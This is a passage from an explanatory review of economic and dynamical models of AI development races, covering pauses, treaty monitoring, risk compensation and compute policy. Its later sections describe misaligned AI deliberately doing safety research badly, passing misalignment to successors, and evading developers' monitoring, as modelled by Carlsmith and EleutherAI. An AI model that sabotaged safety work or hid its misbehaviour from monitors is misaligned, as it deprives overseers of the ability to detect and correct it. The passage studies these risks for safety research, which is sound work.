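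Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result without any increase in resources. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the probability of an existential catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, rises.

If the number of firms passes a critical point, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose a firm values a safe win at 10 and a catastrophe at −30, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9, while entering with an even chance of winning is worth 3.5 − 9 = −5.5. In the Harris School of Public Policy's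 (2026) account of the research, Dziuda says firms keep racing partly because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. This could also explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

The effect of limiting computing power depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical point. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for combining fewer competitors with more support for each. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. In Gan's main model, more resources cannot make AGI safer in this way, because the share spent on safety is fixed and learning depends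 on that share rather than the amount spent.

The two models also differ on whether one firm can get its rivals to slow down by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the value of the rest of a developer's business. With three developers, rivals slow down if this ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Gan's main scenario sets it at exactly three, so a small slowdown by one developer initially leaves the others' speed unchanged.

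Having fewer competitors is not safer in every model. Polborn (2025) describes a contest for a prize in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but additional players reduce recklessness. The most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be stable. Like the case in which Armstrong's teams know only their own skill, this model is a reason to be cautious about mergers as a safety policy, unless a merger leaves a single developer.

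### When a pause is in each country's own interest

In all of these races, competition makes developers take more risk than they would choose together. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion for two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Their model differs mainly in the payoff it assigns to a takeover. Armstrong and colleagues set this payoff at 0, so with an enmity of 1 a takeover is no worse than losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues set it at −C, where C can be larger than the benefit of winning.

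Each country either races or pauses. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a takeover. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure after looking at expert surveys. A country that pauses takes full precautions, so its AI is completely safe if it still wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity.

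In this example, two countries are equally capable and W is 1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent when technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). The table shows a country's payoffs when C is 2, meaning a takeover is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
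| Country pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Country races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if the rival races. Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so each needs to be confident that the other will pause. At a C of 1, by contrast, racing against a country that pauses would be worth 0.57, and each country would race whatever the other did.

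The formulas give the values of C at which a country's choice changes. With these inputs, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches 1.6. Above 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races. If losing is less damaging, with W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty, with W back at 1, lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that cuts precautions is then less sure of winning.

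A pause can be harder to agree on when one country is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. For any C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the weaker country should race, because cutting precautions is its only realistic chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is one reason a leader might doubt that its own restraint would persuade anyone.

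The argument for a pause does not require superintelligence to be perfectly safe. If a paused programme still carried a 5 percent risk of takeover (an invented figure), a mutual pause between equal countries would become stable at a C of 2.0 instead of 1.6. The argument depends much more on how governments value a takeover compared with a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. None of these measures C, and they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. The countries in their model also play the game only once, so neither can watch the other and respond.

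### Agreements between countries that may cheat

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop capability research while continuing safety research. Either country can secretly break the agreement, and its rival can respond. In the illustrative payoffs, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1.0. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both countries would gain from keeping the agreement, but without inspections each would break it.

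Inspections don't have to be very reliable to prevent this. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough, because a country that is caught falls back to a mutual race, worth 1.0, which lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5. The difficulty is detecting cheating early enough to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen capability. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the same project would take 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

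The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need, and each will pay no more for it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time available falls below 6.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is far longer than any of these and would need cheaper or faster monitoring, or some limit on the growth of computing power.

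The effect of such a pause on takeover risk depends on what happens after one country finishes its takeoff period. If both countries race, the global risk is 80 percent. A 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, but only to 79 percent if the other country continues through the dangerous levels on its own. In the second case, Gan assumes that the other country does half as much safety learning as the first, so commitments on safety research may be as important as the pause itself.

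Gan reaches a different conclusion from Roussel and colleagues mainly because they value a takeover differently. In Gan's payoffs, a country that suffers a takeover loses what it would otherwise have, but nothing more. A country that advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of a takeover, which is too low to outweigh the gain from cheating, so an agreement needs inspections. Roussel and colleagues add a further loss for a takeover, which can exceed the benefit of winning. If Gan's payoffs included a further loss of more than 7, on a scale where surviving with full control is worth 5 before costs, each country would do better to pause, regardless of what the other did. However, Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the loss. A government that feared a takeover less would also still have a reason to cheat on one that feared it more.

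## Whether developers use up safety gains by going faster

When safety research makes AI of a given capability less dangerous, a developer can keep the gain as lower risk, or give up some of it by building a stronger AI or building it sooner. The part it gives up is the offset. In Gan's model, for example, racing developers moved faster when a rule raised their safety share. Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

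### A developer without rivals

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an offset that needs no competition. Other people first do an amount S of safety work, and then a developer chooses the capability C of its AI. The probability that the AI doesn't take over is

e^(−C/S),

so an AI twice as capable is equally safe after twice as much safety work. The developer values a takeover at 0, life without AI at k, and an AI that stays under control at C + k. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if that is negative.

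The table applies these formulas to a doubling of safety work, from 2 to 4.

| Developer | Capability, before and after | Takeover probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Does not react to the safety work | 1, 1 | 39%, 22% |
| Prefers life without AI to a takeover (k = 1) | 1, 3 | 39%, 53% |
| Considers them equally bad (k = 0) | 2, 4 | 63%, 63% |
| Considers life without AI worse (k = −1) | 3, 5 | 78%, 71% |

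Safety work backfires when the developer prefers life without AI to a takeover, as most people presumably do. When AI is very dangerous, such a developer builds little or nothing. Safety work makes a stronger AI worth building despite the danger, so the developer accepts a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

The result depends on the developer always gaining from more capability. Suppose the developer with a k of 1 cannot go above a capability of 1, because of cost or technical limits. Its takeover risk is 28 percent when S is 1.5 and 39 percent when S is 2, but falls to 22 percent when S is 4, because the developer cannot raise capability further in response to the extra safety. Trammell expects this rise and fall to be typical. In aviation, early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular, since nobody would fly in aeroplanes as unreliable as the first prototypes.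 Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless flight.

The size of the offset therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on the essay argued that AI companies were not holding back much, which would leave little to offset. Trammell agreed that this was probably true at the time, but expected it to change once AI offered very large benefits and large risks. Overestimating safety work can also add to the danger. If a developer with a k of 0 thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it runs an 86 percent risk instead of a 63 percent risk, however much has actually been done.

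### Safety and performance in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety into speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance, p, and safety, s, follow the production functions

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly its returns diminish. The exponent θ measures how much harder a stronger AI is to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer uses more computing power for safety.

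A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a takeover is s / (1 + s). In the main version of the model, either developer can cause a takeover, whether or not it wins. The winner gets 1 if there is no takeover, and each developer loses d if there is one. Jensen and colleagues compute the Nash equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting each developer's spending in response to the other's.

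The model represents a safety discovery as an increase in A. Solving the equations before and after A doubles shows how large the offset is. The example here uses purely illustrative inputs, with two identical developers, α and β at one half, θ at 1, and A and B both starting at 1.

| Loss from a takeover (d) | Risk before the discovery | Risk after it, with spending unchanged | Risk after it, once developers adjust |
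|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1, as large as the prize | 30% | 17% | 28% |

When d is 0, the developers double their spending on performance and use up half of the gain. When d is 1, they triple it and use up more than four fifths. Developers that fear a takeover run a lower risk throughout, but they were holding back more before the discovery, so they have more reason to speed up after it.

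*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a related model. A curve shows the safest AI available at each level of performance, and a discovery raises the curve. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can cancel the discovery's whole benefit. The exception is a developer already at the highest performance it can practically reach. It cannot go faster, so any safety improvement lowers the risk.

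In one of the group's examples, small discoveries have no effect on total safety. Risk starts to fall only when safety becomes so easy to achieve that developers reach the limit on performance. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, since they are already close to that limit. A discovery can also raise total risk in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It would require the discovery to work equally well at all levels of performance, and the chance of winning to depend on performance in one particular way.

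### How a discovery can raise the total risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a wider range of cases in which a discovery makes things worse. In their model, two countries compete to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, and each can cause a disaster that harms both, such as an accidental war or a takeover. Each country has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. At level 3 it can win without danger.

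Before then, a country can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A country's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, where e is its enmity, and −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so both countries would rather lose than have a disaster. They study equilibria in which each country's choice depends only on the two knowledge levels, and when there are several, they choose the one with the lowest risk.

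In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, and one country is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a country uses it. The countries change their behaviour when the risk of the powerful version crosses about 20 percent and about 17 percent. The overall risks below follow from the paper's equations and inputs.

| Risk each time a country uses the powerful version | What the countries do | Overall risk of disaster |
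|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the powerful version | 10% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version they have | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the overall risk, because both countries stop waiting. Further cuts lower the overall risk, since neither country can become any more reckless. But even when the powerful version's risk falls to 6 percent, the overall risk is still higher than it was before the research began.

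Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for evenly matched countries, provided the weaker version of the technology has a low risk of disaster and a moderate chance of success. Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because hostile countries are willing to use their most powerful technology anyway. The offset remains when a disaster mainly harms the country that caused it, since each country still wants to win.

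This means the timing of publication can matter. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better for researchers to hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or to work on making a less powerful version safer so that governments choose it instead. To follow this advice, researchers would need to know how close a government is to changing its mind. If developers are already going as fast as they can, holding back safety results only keeps the risk higher for longer.

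### Making computing power cheaper or more expensive

A government could also influence the choice between safety and performance through the price of computing power. When the price rises, developers buy less for both purposes. Jensen and colleagues find that this makes identical developers safer if and only if

θ > α / β.

The condition comes from the production functions. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing power by c, its safety, s, is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are one half and θ is 2, halving both amounts raises s by 41 percent, because the weaker AI is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same cut lowers s by 16 percent, so cheaper computing power would increase safety. The direction of the effect therefore depends on θ, which measures how quickly safety problems grow with performance.

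Subsidising only one developer's computing power can make the race safer if the subsidy is large enough. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, so the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. As the price it pays for computing power approaches zero, so does the probability of a takeover. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because it gives the developer more computing power without ending the race. Even a large subsidy works only if the developer cares about winning and not about how powerful its AI is. A company that earns more from a stronger AI would still have a reason to use the cheap computing power for performance.

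Jensen and colleagues find that giving the subsidy to the most careful developer is reliably the best choice only when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and when only the winner can cause a takeover. If both developers can cause one, helping the careful developer may lead its rival to cut precautions by more than the careful developer adds. Subsidising a developer that cares less about a takeover can then be safer, because a lead reduces its need to take risks. These findings come from solving the model at many combinations of inputs rather than from a proof.

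### A race against a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), faster safety research makes developers more willing to hold back. Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Takeover is possible only while the most capable AI is above this threshold, and it would end all profits for both firms.

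A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. In the simplest case, the hazard is h at any distance above the threshold. Two firms at the threshold can race, or they can pace by advancing only as fast as the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(a − b) than if both pace. Pacing together is better for both if h is larger than this difference.

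If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)a, so racing remains an equilibrium until h exceeds (1 − g)a. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values of 2 for a and 1 for b, and an invented hazard of 0.4.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most | Result at a hazard of 0.4 |
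|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Firms race |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Either is possible |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Firms pace |

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Firms that pace advance exactly as fast as the safe threshold rises, so they use every safety improvement to go faster but still run no risk. This result depends on some capability level being completely safe and on both firms knowing where it is. If safety research only made each level somewhat less dangerous, as in Gan's model, firms that used up the gain would remain in danger.

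When racing and pacing are both possible outcomes, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start again. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The same slowdown leads to permanent safety if both firms expect each other to pace. If capability starts far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

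Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. With g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the formula for a constant hazard implies that firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, and up to 0.6 units at a hazard of 0.9. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, report on their unreleased models.

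### When a shared loss drops out of the decision

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to the hazard even though both would suffer from a takeover. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared loss does not affect when rivals deploy in a race to deploy first.

In an invented example, two countries are about to deploy a powerful AI, and each expects the other to go ahead if it waits. Winning the race is worth 10 if there is no takeover, losing it is worth 0, and the chance of takeover is 30 percent whoever deploys. If a country loses L in a takeover, deploying first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3L, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.3L. Deploying is better by 7 whatever L is, so each country deploys even when L exceeds about 23 and deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide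 region", and finds that it widens as the loss from a takeover grows.

This can happen even if the two countries would not suffer equally. If one country would lose 30 in a takeover and the other 300, each still gains 7 by going first. The loss cancels because each country would lose the same amount whether it or its rival caused the takeover. If a country lost an additional 30 when its own AI caused the takeover, going first would be worth 2 less than waiting.

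The probability of takeover also has to be the same for both countries. Suppose one country's AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. At an L of 100, going first is worth −23 to the safer country and waiting is worth −40, so the advantage of going first is 17, up from 7 when both have a 30 percent chance. The less safe country now does better by waiting, at −30 compared with −34. A safety discovery that only one country has could therefore make it hurry, while its rival would wait if the loss were large enough.

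Most importantly, each country has to believe that the other will deploy anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, and a country would have reason to wait whenever L was above 23. Tan assumes that the race is already under way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries can choose a mutual pause, and a large loss from takeover makes that pause stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can also change the hazard by slowing down, so the loss it shares with its rival still affects its choice.

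Tan proposes two ways to remove the incentive to go first. One is to make the deployer liable for 2D, where D is each player's loss, so that it takes both losses into account. The other is to share the prize through a windfall clause. In the example, going first would bring no gain if winner and loser each received 5. No court could collect damages after a takeover, but Tan argues that liability could still deter a deployer, because the deployer doesn't know in advance whether a misaligned AI would cause a takeover or limited damage that the deployer would have to pay for.

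### Safety research that speeds up capability

Safety research may also advance AI capabilities directly, even if the developer does not intend it to. For example, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Unlike the offset, this spillover would speed up even a developer that was already going as fast as it could, because the research itself makes a stronger AI possible.

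In Trammell's model, such a spillover would raise the upper limit on capability. With a k of 1 and a limit of 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 lowered the risk from 39 to 22 percent. If the same work also doubles the limit, the developer builds an AI of capability 2 and the risk returns to 39 percent. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its app leaves out this possibility, but expects the resulting offset to be smaller than for developers far from their limit.

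The AI Futures Project counts a fifth of the computing power used for safety research as contributing to capability research. Under a rule that gives 70 percent of computing power to customers, 25 percent to safety and 5 percent to capability, this spillover doubles the effective share for capability from 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's equations, where pace grows with the square root of computing power, the developer would then advance 41 percent faster at any given capability and date. If capability research had its usual 50 percent, the same spillover would make the developer only 5 percent faster. Spillover therefore speeds up development most when a rule leaves little computing power for capability research.

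Regulators would struggle to exclude spillovers by deciding which projects count as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares AI models' scores on common safety tests with a measure of general capability that explains about 70 percent of their performance across tests. When a safety score closely follows general capability, a company can raise the score just by building a more capable AI, then present the increase as progress on safety.

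The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a required minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, rather than judge its purpose. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capability, and rise to about 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

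If honest safety research produces a capability insight, publishing it prevents one company from gaining a private advantage, but every company can then use it, and the whole industry may advance faster than if one company had kept it secret. Companies may also avoid testing safety methods on their best models for fear of revealing how those models work, which would make the research less relevant to the most dangerous AI. The project would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's internal design, while auditors with full access made sure that they published any capability progress.

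As an alternative, it suggests that auditors verify the safety work in private and estimate how much each company would gain from using the capability insights in its own models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum based on the size of this spillover. This would let researchers work on a company's most advanced models without exposing those models, but the auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

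## Safety research done by the AI systems themselves

In Gan's model, AI speeds up capability research tenfold over the takeoff period, and in some versions safety research also becomes up to three times as productive. These versions assume the AI does its safety work honestly. A misaligned AI might do the work badly on purpose, or use it to make its successors misaligned too. Successful safety research would then require cooperative AI, which itself depends on successful safety research, so a small early advantage on either side could grow.

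Some supporters of racing to AGI argue that safety research depends on advanced AI, so slowing capability progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this argument but reject racing overall, partly because they expect it to make safety research less effective.

### A capability frontier and a safety range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a verbal model of the problem. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith lists three things that help:

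- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control of what an AI is motivated to do.
- Risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the limit of the range are, and where the next advance would put them.
- Capability restraint stops or redirects development before the frontier leaves the range.

An invented example shows how safety research, pauses and risk evaluation interact. Suppose the capability frontier starts at 100 and the safety range reaches 130. If the frontier grows by 5 percent a month and the range by 3 percent, the frontier leaves the range after 13.6 months. A three-month pause in capability, with safety research continuing, postpones this to month 21.3. If there is no pause but AI raises the range's growth to 6 percent a month from month 12, the frontier never leaves the range. The same help from month 15 comes too late unless the developer has paused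 before the frontier leaves the range. The arithmetic omits risk evaluation, but the developer needs it to know when to pause.

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, AI that is safe to use improves all three factors, which makes stronger AI safe to use. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. Carlsmith sees the best opportunity in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but still unable to disempower humanity. A developer that can pause only once would get the most AI help by pausing there. Carlsmith doesn't assume that such a stage exists or would last long enough to be useful.

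He considers the three most fundamental objections to relying on AI for safety work to be that people may be unable to judge whether the work is good, that AI that wants power may sabotage safety research while doing capability research well, and that any AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. The first problem can arise even if the AI has no bad intentions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear test of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Even correct results could together lead to an overconfident conclusion that an AI is safe.

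Some researchers therefore want humans to make radical progress on alignment before relying on AI. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish, on current evidence, to give up such a powerful source of help, though he wants as much capability restraint as possible. A commenter on the essay questioned the model because the frontier and the range aren't independent and every developer has its own. Carlsmith acknowledges both complications and leaves them out for simplicity. He also gives no growth rates, so one can't use his model to predict whether the safety loop would outpace the capabilities loop.

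### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI's 2026 dynamical model quantifies this contest. It covers the labour that goes into building the next generation of AI and divides the AI's share into two pools. In uncooperative labour, the AI behaves in ways that later, better audits would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to pass this behaviour on to its successors. In cooperative labour, the AI behaves acceptably and tends to pass that on. The model classifies labour by task rather than by system, so an AI that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks contributes to both pools.

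Three processes change the balance between the pools:

- Each pool reproduces itself, since new AI inherits much from the systems and training methods before it.
- Cooperative AI and human developers accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, through oversights or a poor understanding of training. EleutherAI calls this leakage, and it goes only one way.
- Developers and cooperative AI find misbehaviour and correct it. Uncooperative AI makes misbehaviour harder to find, and so does the growing complexity of AI systems, even when no AI is trying to hide anything.

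### The equations

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, so that the cooperative share is 1 − u. Let h be the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. Three further quantities track detection, each measured relative to total AI labour: b is misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed, s is misbehaviour they have fixed, and e is everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight. They change as follows:

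u′ = γ × (P_u / P − u)

h′ = −h

b′ = P_m / P − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = P_e / P − e

A prime means the rate of change per unit of growth in AI labour, rather than per unit of time. One unit is growth by a factor of 2.718, so a doubling of AI labour takes 0.69 units. P is the total production of new labour, P_u is the uncooperative part of it, and P_m and P_e are the production of monitoring and of obstacles to monitoring. In the first equation, the uncooperative share of AI labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new production, at a speed set by γ. The other equations contain the terms −h, −b, −s and −e because h, b, s and e are measured relative to AI labour, so its growth dilutes them.

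In EleutherAI's central settings, humans and AI leak at the same rate k and are equally good at monitoring, which shortens the remaining formulas. Before any correction, the new uncooperative labour is

N = k × (1 − u + h) + r × u,

where r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. Developers correct the fraction x = s / (b + s + e), which gives

P_u = (1 − x) × N

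P = 1 − u + h + ru − δxN

P_m = c × (1 − u + h)

P_e = c₀ × P + a × c × u.

Here δ is the fraction of corrected labour that is wasted instead of becoming cooperative, for example because a filter blocks the output. The parameter a measures how much a unit of uncooperative labour adds to evasion, relative to how much a unit of cooperative labour adds to monitoring. Both c and c₀ are close to 1.

| Setting | Central value | Where it comes from |
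|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start (u) | 5% | About 2.5% observed misbehaviour, assuming developers observe half |
| Human labour relative to AI labour at the start (h) | 5 | An estimate that AI speeds up its developers by 20% |
| Leakage (k) | 0.062 | Chosen to keep today's share roughly steady |
| Relative self-reproduction (r) | 1 | Assumption that neither pool has an advantage |
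| Rate of correction (ρ) | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves about every four months, while AI labour doubles about every five |
| Evasion compared with monitoring (a) | 2 | Judgment |
| Corrected labour that goes to waste (δ) | 0.7 | Judgment |
| Speed of turnover (γ) | 1.75 | The pace of major model releases |

The data on observed misbehaviour come from OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tests, neither of which measures behaviour in actual AI development. The assumption that developers observe half of the misbehaviour has even weaker support, since EleutherAI considers anything from 30 to 90 percent plausible.

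### One path, step by step

At the start, human and cooperative AI labour produce 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) = 0.369 units of uncooperative labour, and existing uncooperative labour produces another 0.05. Developers correct 28 percent of these 0.419 units, because they observe half of all misbehaviour and have fixed 56 percent of what they observe. The remaining 0.302 units are 5.1 percent of the total production of 5.92. This is almost the same as the existing share of 5 percent, so the uncooperative share of all labour hardly changes at first.

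The uncooperative share of new labour starts to rise as AI takes over the work, because human labour adds to the uncooperative pool only through leakage, whereas uncooperative AI also reproduces itself. If human labour were negligible and everything else stayed the same, leakage would be 0.059 and reproduction 0.05, giving 0.109. After the same 28 percent correction, 0.078 would remain out of a total production of 0.979, or 8.0 percent.

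As the uncooperative pool grows, it does more to evade detection, so developers correct a smaller fraction of it. The figures below are calculated from the equations and central settings, with AI labour doubling every five months.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Months from the start | Uncooperative share | Part of misbehaviour observed | Observed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
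| Equal | 12 | 6% | 49% | 3.0% |
| 10 times | 28 | 10% | 45% | 4.6% |
| 100 times | 45 | 15% | 42% | 6.2% |
| Long run | – | 25% | 34% | 8.4% |

EleutherAI treats a share above 10 percent as high-risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, the share crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour. It passes 20 percent only when there is thousands of times as much AI labour as human labour, more than five years after the two are equal. The 25 percent limit is therefore very distant. The limit doesn't depend on the starting share, so fixing today's misbehaviour would delay the rise towards it without changing it.

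### How far extra safety work moves the outcome

EleutherAI finds that the share would fall to just under 10 percent if leakage were about half as high as in its central estimate, if uncooperative labour reproduced about 30 percent less effectively, or if monitoring were about three times as effective. Developers could achieve the last of these themselves by monitoring three times as much. To reach the same share by correcting known problems faster, they would have to correct them six times as fast.

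The table extends this calculation, using the same equations, to other amounts of effort.

| Effort compared with the central setting | More monitoring only | Faster correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Nearly all AI labour uncooperative | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| The same | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Twice | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Three times | Just under 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Six times | 7% | About 10% | 2% |

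Improving both monitoring and correction works much better than improving either alone, because developers have to find a problem and then correct it to get any benefit. With present monitoring, even instant correction would leave about 8 percent of labour uncooperative. By the same arithmetic, perfect monitoring at the present speed of correction would leave about 5 percent.

EleutherAI concludes that developers invest too little in safety and suggests roughly tripling that investment. This suggestion assumes that tripling investment triples monitoring. If monitoring grew only with the square root of spending, as computing power for capability research does in Gan's model, tripling the monitoring would take nine times the money.

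Slowing the growth of AI labour may have the same effect. EleutherAI's equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, so the speed of takeoff makes no difference if everything speeds up together. But EleutherAI estimates the rate of correction from calendar time, with known misbehaviour halving in about four months. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months and corrections came no faster, the rate of correction relative to that growth would halve, and in the long run nearly all AI labour would be uncooperative. If AI labour grew at a third of the expected pace while monitoring and correction kept theirs, the uncooperative share would be 5 percent, the same as if monitoring and correction were both tripled.

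### Where a small change tips the outcome

The long-run uncooperative share rises gradually with leakage up to a threshold, then jumps. With the other settings unchanged, the equations give a share of 25 percent at a leakage of 0.062, 33 percent at 0.070 and 48 percent at 0.079. Above about 0.080, correction can no longer hold the uncooperative pool at an intermediate level, and it eventually makes up nearly all AI labour. EleutherAI's estimates of leakage from human labour range from 0.062 to 0.083, which includes this threshold.

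The outcome is even more sensitive to self-reproduction. If uncooperative labour reproduces just 4 percent more effectively than cooperative labour, the 25 percent plateau disappears. EleutherAI has little evidence about the ratio of the two reproduction rates. It sets the ratio at 1 partly because both pools consist of AI labour reproducing itself, so the rates should be similar. It also gives a weak further reason, that cooperative AI may be able to copy any successful strategy uncooperative AI uses to spread. Uncooperative AI might reproduce less well because it has to work covertly and gets less human help, but it might also spread with little effort by using work that cooperative AI has already done.

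Lowering leakage again after the tipping point might not reverse the outcome. At the central settings, an uncooperative share above roughly 93 percent would keep growing, although a share of 50 percent would fall back to 25 percent. The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because EleutherAI built the model for a small uncooperative pool. The model leaves out open conflict between the pools and the possibility that alarmed developers would move resources from building AI to correcting it. Near the tipping point, the change would also be so slow that AI labour would have to grow by an unrealistic amount to complete it.

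EleutherAI draws many combinations of settings at random to cover its uncertainty. In 35 percent of them, the uncooperative share ends below 10 percent. Most of the others fail faster than the central path. Of the runs that end above 20 percent, half cross that level by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour, and the fastest tenth cross it when the two are about equal.
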